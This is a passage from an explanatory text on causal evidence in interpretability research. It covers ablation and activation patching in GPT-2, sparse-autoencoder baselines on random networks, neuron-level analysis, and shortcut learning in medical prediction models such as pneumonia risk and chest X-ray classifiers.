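A head might supply something that the model needs for any text. Removing it would then harm copying even if it had no special connection with copying. Huang therefore subtracted the harm that the same ablations did to the sums:

0.412 − 0.273 = 0.139

Removing the selected heads harmed arithmetic about two-thirds as much as it harmed copying. The difference, 0.139, was larger than the average for random sets of heads, 0.011, but about 77 of the 1,000 random sets produced a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to reporting a single rerun with 500 prompts per task. In that rerun, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. Removing the selected heads still clearly harmed copying more than removing either control group did, so the effect on copying was real, but there was no good evidence that it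 was specific to copying.

The result was different for DistilGPT2, a smaller, 72-head relative of GPT-2. Its top five heads had an average effect of 0.586 on copying, or 0.492 after subtracting their effect on arithmetic (p = 0.001).

Arithmetic is also a poor comparison task because GPT-2 small can't do it, so the test can't show whether the heads matter for another skill that the model has. Continuing a well-known phrase or choosing the right verb form would be a better comparison.

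The earlier paper *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives another reason for doubt. It reports that two heads in GPT-2 small's sixth layer perform induction, one of them specialising in longer repeated passages. Neither is among Huang's top five, although the task was designed to require induction.

### The ladder of claims

Huang arranges claims about a head on a ladder, where each rung needs more evidence than the one below it.

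| Rung | What it says about a head and copying | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correlation | The head's activity varies with how well the model copies | Not the aim of the study |
| 2. Decodability | Someone could read the word to be copied from the head's output | Not the aim of the study |
| 3. Intervention effect | Changing the head changes copying, by more than changing comparable heads does | Supported |
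| 4. Specific causal contribution | The head matters more for copying than for other tasks | Not supported |
| 5. Mechanistic role | The head does a particular step of the copying in a known way | Not tested |

The second and third rungs are easy to confuse. A head's output may contain a word that no later part of the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) argues from image models that neither decodability nor causality implies the other.

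Even on the third rung, the claim covers only the prompts and the kind of ablation tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) add in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such an effect does not show that the behaviour has a unique location in the network. An average can also hide differences between prompts. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a component that seemed important for the whole task of finding the right name but was involved only when the two names came in one order.

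Wang and colleagues went further, proposing that GPT-2 small finds the name by noting the names so far, ruling out any that appears twice, and copying the one that is left. The heads they credited with the last step did copy names. When the researchers fed a name through these heads' matrices, that name was among the top five outputs over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

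The proposed mechanism also predicted a new kind of error. If "Mary" appears twice as well, the model should have trouble ruling out "John". Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the model's error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%. Any extra sentence might have confused the model, so the researchers also tried one that repeated "John", as a placebo. The error rate was then only 0.4%, which makes the errors with "Mary" much harder to explain as general disruption.

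### Replacing a head's output instead of deleting it

A head may never output zero in normal use, so part of the harm may come from replacing its output with an unusual value. Huang acknowledges this problem but did not test other replacements.

Wang and colleagues call zero "an arbitrary value" and use mean-ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many prompts. This removes information that varies between the prompts but keeps what they share, so the treatment depends on which prompts are used. If every prompt contained a repeated name, the average would still indicate that some name was repeated. To remove that information, they average over sentences with three different names.

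The average of a head's outputs may be a value that the head never produces. Resample-ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another real prompt, which is more realistic but brings in information from that prompt. The results vary so much with the choice of prompt that McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacements for each ablation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare these methods to giving a drug without measuring the dose. Suppose one number in a network is 5 when a statement is true and 1 when it is false. The midpoint, 3, favours neither. For a true statement, they would define the dose of a replacement value v as

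dose = (v − 3) / 2

so the original value has a dose of +1, the midpoint 0, and the value for a false statement −1. Zero-ablation has a dose of −1.5. Someone who meant to delete the signal has actually inserted a stronger "false" signal than a false statement would produce.

### When other parts compensate

A head can be important even if removing it barely changes the model's output. Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that normally copy the name to the end, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they called backups, had taken over much of the copying.

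An outcome is overdetermined when several causes are each enough to produce it. If either of two heads can supply a name, removing one doesn't change the output, and a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats overdetermination as the main weakness of causal methods for studying networks, including ablation.

Compensation is often only partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's score. If removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3. McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers near the middle of a model with 7 billion parameters and found that later layers made up about 70% of the lost effect.

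Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measuring parts one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely inactive backup from a part that does nothing. They instead measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and look for effects that grow. This method ranked a known backup in GPT-2 small above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

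They also checked that the backups were responding to the loss of those particular heads. Of 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 most similar to the main heads in depth and in the damage their removal caused. When they removed these sets instead of the main heads, the success rate fell to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. This is a stricter control than Huang's, because removing the comparison heads did about as much damage as removing the main heads.

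Ahmad and colleagues think many backup components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, rather than switching on only after an ablation. On their account, the ablation just weakens the signal these components oppose. A component that switches on after damage should change suddenly at some dose of ablation, whereas one that was already opposing the signal should oppose it steadily less as the dose increases. In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 components changed roughly in a straight line with the dose, and 52 of those were opposing the signal. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name-finding task behaved the same way. Under either explanation, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a head has a small role.

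Compensation might explain why the two known induction heads are missing from Huang's top five. Huang removed heads one at a time, so if these two can replace each other, neither would seem important. Removing both together would test this.

### Activation patching

Activation patching gives a researcher more control over what changes than ablation does. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the output of one part of the network, then runs the Colosseum prompt with the saved output inserted in the same place and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are in English and are about where a landmark is, so patching a part that only handles the language or the type of question should have little effect.

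For Huang's task, the second prompt could differ from the first only in its fourth word. A head that supports language processing in general would produce much the same output for both prompts, so swapping that output should do little. If the head carries the word to be copied, the swap should change the answer. This would test for a specific role more directly than subtracting the effect on arithmetic.

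Patching works in two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising and denoising. Noising inserts an output from the altered prompt into a normal run and tests whether the part is needed. Denoising inserts a normal output into the altered run and tests whether the part is enough to restore the answer. They find different things when two parts, A and B, work together:

| How A and B combine | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
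|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | Breaks the behaviour | Restores nothing |
| Either one is enough | Changes nothing | Restores the behaviour |

Denoising can reveal redundant parts that an ablation misses, but it can miss parts that work only in combination. Patching also doesn't test whatever the two prompts have in common. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that if a researcher replaces only part of a component's output, the patch may work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

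The effect measured by patching one part of a model may change when another part changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove that single patches can miss such interactions. They also tested one case by changing two connected heads in GPT-2 small on a name-finding task. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.6% of its usual size. They regard this result as exploratory, and it covers only one connection, but it suggests that single patches are sometimes a good guide to what happens when two parts change together.

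## Learned features compared with those of untrained networks

Attention heads are part of a network's design, but many interpretability researchers study learned features, which have to be discovered. These are patterns inside a trained network that supposedly represent something, such as French text or a famous bridge. Researchers usually find them by training a second, simpler model on the network's internal numbers. That second model might find convincing features in any numbers it was given, which is a rival explanation that doesn't arise with heads.

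### How a direction comes to be called a feature

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for each token. Google's Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 of them per token at each layer, so each layer represents a token as a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions between the numbers.

A researcher uses a probe to look for one chosen concept in a network's activations. The researcher might collect the activations for 1,000 film reviews, label each review positive or negative, and train a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights are set during training to predict the labels as well as possible. If the probe also predicts the labels of new reviews well, the researcher may call the direction defined by these weights the network's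 sentiment feature.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and its decoder uses that list to rebuild x:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and each z is the amount of that direction in x. Researchers call each such unit a latent. In the standard design, training minimises

(size of the error in rebuilding x)² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

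where λ sets how strongly the second term discourages the SAE from using many latents at once. The idea behind this is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time.

To label a latent, researchers collect the passages that activate it most, and a language model writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". Another model then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the latent. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

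Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet, states that this method "uncovers the way that the model represents different concepts". This implies that the network learned the feature in training and uses it to produce its output, but a high interpretability score does not establish either. For example, a latent that responds to the word "Tuesday" can be described accurately even if the network learned nothing about the word, because the word is already in the input text.

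### SAEs on untrained networks

A null model is a system that lacks the property being claimed, and researchers run the same analysis on it for comparison. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on four altered versions of each.

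| Version | How the researchers made it | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | They took the network as it was before training | The text and the network's design are enough to produce such features |
| All weights random | They replaced each set of weights with noise of the same average and spread | Only the typical size of the trained weights matters |
| All but the embeddings random | They did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the list of numbers each token starts with | The features come from the embeddings, not from later layers |
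| Noise control | They kept the trained network but gave a token new random numbers each time it appeared | The scoring method gives everything a high score |

The comparison used a sample of 100 latents from each SAE. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained network and the first three altered versions got similar interpretability scores, while the noise control scored close to chance. The scoring method therefore doesn't give high scores to everything, and the latents in the untrained networks did respond consistently to something, though not because of training.

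The latents from the randomised networks mostly responded to particular tokens. Even a network with random weights turns the same token into a similar pattern each time, which an SAE can pick up. Heap and colleagues measured how token-specific the latents were using entropy, which is 0 bits for a latent that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the randomised ones.

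Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, because the noise control had high entropy at every layer. Its latents responded to many tokens without any pattern. A latent with both high entropy and an accurate description is much harder to dismiss than a latent with only one of them.

The gap in interpretability scores between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest Pythia models. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the scores clearly separated trained one-layer networks from random ones, and another in which SAEs found far more structure in trained chess networks than in random ones.

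### Putting the randomness in the SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. This comparison tests whether an SAE's directions are the network's own features or just happen to be useful, but it can't show whether the network learned anything.

The first test used artificial data, where the right answer was known. Each data point was the sum of about 20 directions, drawn from 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space, and some directions were much more common than others. SAEs of four designs explained 71% of the variance, which would usually count as fairly good. But three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so SAEs can succeed at this task.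 But an SAE can also reconstruct its data well from mostly wrong directions.

For real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the researchers built three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions d keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns. If this SAE scores as well as a normal one, the score doesn't depend on having learned the directions.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights decide what each latent responds to, and the SAE learns only the decoder and how strong a response has to be to count. This tests whether an arbitrary mixture of activations can pass for a concept.
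- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. This tests whether small adjustments to random directions are enough.

The best baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. For probing, which here means predicting a concept such as sentiment from a single latent, the baseline scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72. For causal editing, the baseline scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72. The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. For example, an edit might change latents so that the model places Paris in Japan but still outputs French as the language Parisians speak.

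These headline figures take the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing result is damaging for SAEs. Guessing would score 0.50. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above that, and the SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.19 above it. Korznikov and colleagues point out that when an SAE has tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

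The editing result is less damaging than it looks because the soft-frozen decoder isn't very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore have learned a lot about the network. When the researchers raised the required similarity to the random start from 0.8 to 0.95, the SAE's editing score fell to 0.68, and completely random directions scored only 0.55.

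Even a score of 0.55 may be little better than making no edit. On another model, Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. An edit that changes nothing still earns about half the maximum score because it leaves all the other facts intact.

The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, across models, layers and baselines. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. These counts fit that interpretation better than the claim that SAEs are no better than random.

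### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some false positives were to be expected.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the name to any analysis that still returns an explanation when researchers run it on a system without the relevant mechanism. It separates four kinds of failure, illustrated here with an imaginary sentiment feature:

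| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The finding depends on chance or on the number of tests | A researcher tries 1,000 directions and reports the one that best matches sentiment |
| Misspecification | No explanation of the permitted kind fits well | The researcher looks for one direction, but the network represents sentiment in a more complicated way |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different directions predict sentiment equally well |
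| Mismatch with the claim | The researcher measures something other than what the claim is about | A probe can read sentiment from the activations, so the researcher concludes that the network uses it |

Correcting for the number of tests would have been enough for the salmon. For features, the paper proposes testing against randomised networks:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculate it for the trained network.
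2. Make B copies of the network with random weights.
3. Repeat the whole method on each copy, including training a new probe.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe for sentiment classifies 81% of 1,000 reviews correctly, which is about 20 standard errors above guessing. The researcher then makes 20 untrained copies of the network, with random weights. One copy reaches 82% and the others score below 81%. Counting the trained network, 2 of the 21 networks score at least 81%, so p = 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is not significant at the 5 per cent level. If none of the copies had reached 81%, p would have been 1/21, or about 0.048. This calculation works because, if training made no difference, each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to score highest, just as each set of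 four teacups was equally likely in Fisher's experiment.

The paper reports results for sentiment probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, and on 100 random copies. At every layer, the probe on the trained network did much better than guessing but was not distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

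BERT may still represent sentiment. A probe on a random network can learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative, because the random layers still pass on which words are in the review. The test measures what the trained network adds to that. In a third example, the paper used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Adding random layers on top of them reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers kept more of the information and were clearly ahead by the end of the network.

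If a feature scores higher than those from a random network, this supports the causal claim that training raised the score. But training changes everything in a network at once, so the test doesn't show which part of training mattered. The paper suggests narrower null models that can help identify it, such as a partly trained network or one with a single randomised block. A higher score also doesn't show that the network uses the feature. To test that, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

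### Explanations that fit equally well

Competing features can each pass all these tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two internal parts, A and B. Its output is 1 if either part is 1. To test an explanation of the output, a researcher sets the parts that the explanation leaves out to zero and checks that the output still matches X. The explanations "A produces the output", "B produces the output" and "both produce the output" all pass perfectly.

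Choosing the simplest explanation would eliminate the only complete one and leave a tie between the explanation that mentions only A and the one that mentions only B. Different experiments can rule out both. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the B-only explanation predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the A-only explanation. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which experiments will separate the candidates.

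SAEs have a similar problem with directions. Suppose a network represents "red" and "square" as two directions at right angles, and a red square activates each with a strength of 1. An SAE could rebuild these activations exactly with two latents, whose strengths add up to 2, or with a single "red square" latent halfway between the two directions, with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). The single latent has the smaller penalty. If the SAE has spare latents, training can therefore favor a "red square" feature that the network doesn't have.

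The paper argues that researchers who believe a network runs one particular algorithm, and that their job is to find it, still need evidence that rules out the alternatives. If several explanations fit the evidence, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

### Changing a feature to see what happens

The best evidence for SAE features comes from interventions. In 2024, Anthropic researchers strongly amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released a demo that let people adjust features of Llama 3 in the same way, and described it in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. The company had retired the demo by February 2026.

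General disruption could make a model produce nonsense, but it would be unlikely to make the model write about one particular bridge. The result of amplifying the direction therefore shows that the direction has a specific effect. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the direction in the same way without amplification.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason for caution about assuming that a direction stands for one concept. Hewitt trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. If the direction stood for one concept, applying it more strongly should have given more of that concept. In another experiment, two directions each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third. Hewitt set out to find such directions, so they don't show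 that SAE features usually behave this way, and he accepts that steering and probes often work well.

Researchers can also test the features as a set by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them and measuring how much worse the model performs. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who has worked on SAEs at OpenAI, mostly agreed but wanted researchers to also judge SAEs on how well people can explain their latents. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that nobody knew how to evaluate SAEs properly, but guessed that they could still be useful.

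### Going back to single neurons

Researchers can also avoid the possibility that an SAE invents its features by not using an SAE. A language model has MLP layers between its attention layers, and these are made up of neurons that each output a single number. Researchers had mostly given up on interpreting neurons one at a time because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

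In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these outputs have one main job in the language model Qwen3-32B. He calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

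*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated concepts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it added "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

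*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that describing a model's computation takes about as few neurons as SAE features, which removes one reason for preferring SAEs.

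*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes an intermediate position. Linsefors expects neurons to be free of superposition, but does not expect the same of the running list of activations that the layers pass along. Heap and Korznikov and their colleagues trained their SAEs on those activations.

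Model size is another difficulty. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, which leaves far more neurons to interpret even if each one is easy to read.

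A neuron is part of the network itself, so it can't be an artifact of a second model, but its description still needs a comparison. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire, but the comparison was with random text, which seldom mentions anything relevant to a particular neuron. Neurons in an untrained network might also do well on that test if they respond to particular words, as Heap and colleagues' latents did.

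Another of their tests would be much harder for an untrained network to pass. They switched a neuron off, used its description to simulate its strong activations, and put the simulated values back, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A network with random weights predicts text so badly that removing a neuron does no meaningful damage, so a description would have nothing to repair.

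## Medical prediction models: when a predictive feature is not a cause

In medical prediction models, the features are entries in patients' records, not patterns inside a network. A model can predict well using a feature that does not cause the outcome. With one pneumonia model from the 1990s, treating a predictive feature as a cause could have killed patients.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which would save money and spare those patients the dangers of a hospital stay. The most accurate models were neural networks. But a simpler system that produced readable rules had learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

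Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the asthma patients in the data died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned this pattern, and perhaps others like it that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression over them, a simpler method whose weights people can read and correct.

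This table uses invented numbers to show what could have gone wrong. Suppose that, within each row, patients were equally ill on arrival whichever care they received.

| Patients | Died in intensive care | Died in ordinary care | Died overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 54 of 900 (6%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 79 of 1,000 (7.9%) |
| Without asthma | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 1,080 of 9,000 (12%) | 1,120 of 10,000 (11.2%) |

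A model whose only input is whether a patient has asthma will correctly predict a 7.9% risk of death for those who do. If the hospital then sends all 1,000 of them home, and home care is no better than ordinary hospital care, about 250 will die instead of 79. The prediction was accurate only while doctors kept treating asthma patients as they had before.

"Asthma lowers the risk" may be true as a causal claim. If the patients with and without asthma were otherwise alike, having asthma improved a patient's chances under the hospital's usual practice, because the hospital sent patients with asthma to intensive care. With the same care, asthma raised the risk, from 4% to 6% with intensive care and from 12% to 25% without it. Intensive care is a mediator, a step through which asthma affects survival, and not a confounder. To decide about care, the hospital needs to know the effect of intensive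 care on a patient with asthma, which is the difference between 6% and 25%.

The real data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. None of the 46 features recorded intensive care, so nobody could have made a table like this from them. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk about the project, the explanation came from doctors, who said the rule was "probably" a true pattern. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. They might therefore arrive with milder pneumonia, in which case intensive care would explain less of their lower death rate.

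Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a newer kind of readable model on the data. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. Patients who had not had a certain blood test were also at lower risk, but cancelling the test would not have saved lives. Their risk was probably lower because doctors seldom ordered the test for people who looked healthy.

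They suggest repairing the model by deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it. In the invented example, a model without the term would predict the overall death rate for every patient, which is 1,199 in 11,000, or 10.9%. That is still less than half the 25% risk that asthma patients would face at home. A retrained model might also recover some of the pattern from related features such as wheezing. The expert therefore has to supply a risk that the records don't contain.

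### Three claims about one feature

People can mean at least three different things when they say that a feature matters.

| Claim | What a researcher has to compare |
|---|---|
| Asthma affects whether patients die | Patients with and without asthma who are otherwise alike |
| The asthma entry changes the model's prediction | The same record with and without the entry |
| The asthma entry explains the model's accuracy | The model's accuracy when the entry does and doesn't carry its usual information |

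Importance scores rank features by how much a model relies on them. Caruana and colleagues mention three: how far accuracy falls without the feature, how accurate predictions are using the feature alone, and the largest change the feature can make to any patient's prediction. Such scores are at most evidence that the feature changes the model's output.

To see why they can't establish an effect on patients, take the invented records again. A model that adds up risk scores on the log-odds scale would give asthma a score of

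ln(79 / 921) − ln(1,120 / 8,880) ≈ −0.39

If asthma medicines protected the lungs and intensive care made no difference, the numbers of deaths with and without asthma could still be the same as in the original example. The model and every importance score would then be identical, but sending asthma patients home would be safe instead of deadly.

The fall in accuracy without a feature can understate how much that feature contributes to accuracy, because other features may carry the same information. If wheezing carries nearly the same information as asthma, removing either one alone may barely reduce accuracy. Redundancy can hide an attention head's role in the same way.

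### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

When a chest X-ray model correctly identifies pneumonia on new X-rays, the obvious explanation is that it recognises signs of pneumonia. The rival explanation is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that correlates with the right answer in its data but isn't what its developers wanted it to recognise.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease than to one without it, so random guessing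 gives an AUC of 0.5.

A model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH data scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two systems combined. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone, 0.733 on NIH's alone, and 0.815 on Indiana's. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, scored 0.861 on the combined set.

The high combined score is easier to understand as an average over pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. From the two systems' overall pneumonia rates, about 73% of pairs match an ill patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH. In another 18.5% both patients are from Mount Sinai, in 6.8% both are from NIH, and in the remaining 1.7% the ill patient is from NIH. If the model ranks all the pairs in the largest group correctly, and does as well within each system as Zech and colleagues measured, its AUC is at least

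0.73 + 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 ≈ 0.93

which almost exactly matches the real score. A model that recognised only pneumonia would be unlikely to rank 73% of pairs almost perfectly and do so much worse on the others.

A network could have recognised the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most other parts of the image also indicated which hospital the X-ray came from.

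They then varied how strongly a patient's hospital system predicted pneumonia. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, with the same overall pneumonia rate but different rates at the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two systems | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
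| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the model did equally well in Indiana and at the hospitals it was trained on. This counts against the idea that Indiana's X-rays were just harder to classify. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its individual scores are imprecise, but the gap between Indiana and the training hospitals was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets.

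### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a lung collapse caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. A model could therefore learn to recognise the drain, and would then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that scored 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without.

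They trained linear probes on the activations of MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, to look for the same shortcut. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains, 0.812 without and 0.839 overall. The model's confidence began to differ between the groups in its later layers, and they interpreted this as a sign of shortcut learning.

The scores are weak evidence that drains explain the accuracy. Within a group where every X-ray has a drain, the drain can't help separate ill patients from healthy ones. If drains explained much of the accuracy, the overall score should be well above the score for X-rays with a drain and the score for those without, just as the overall score was higher when Zech and colleagues combined X-rays from two hospital systems. According to the labels, 63% of X-rays with a pneumothorax had a drain, but so did 46% of X-rays without a pneumothorax, so sorting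 by drains alone would score only about 0.59.

But those labels are doubtful. People had marked drains only on X-rays with a pneumothorax. For the rest, Pedersen and colleagues used the output of another network, trained for *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025). They examined five X-rays themselves and found drains in three that were labelled as having none.

A stronger design controls how often the shortcut and the disease occur together. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) builds training sets in which 75% of patients with a pneumothorax have a drain and 75% of the others don't. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) did something similar with a patient's sex and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In 95% of their training images, the patient was either a man with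 an effusion or a woman without one.

Their standard model scored 79% both on an ordinary test set and on one where sex and effusion were unrelated. When they reversed the relationship, so that most patients with an effusion were women, the score fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The ordinary test had not revealed this problem. Repeating the rare combinations more often during training raised that score to 84%.

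### Editing and swapping X-rays

Editing an X-ray tests a model in the way that changing only the name on a job application tests an employer. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a tool that takes a real X-ray and a short instruction, such as "right upper lobe mass", and generates a version of the X-ray with that finding. They took X-rays from patients with no recorded abnormality, made six versions of each with a different finding, and compared four models' predictions on the original and edited images.

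Adding one finding raised the predictions for others. In the model Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every finding by 20 to 58 percentile points, relative to the model's usual predictions. Cooke and colleagues concluded that the models use any sign of illness as a shortcut for predicting every diagnosis.

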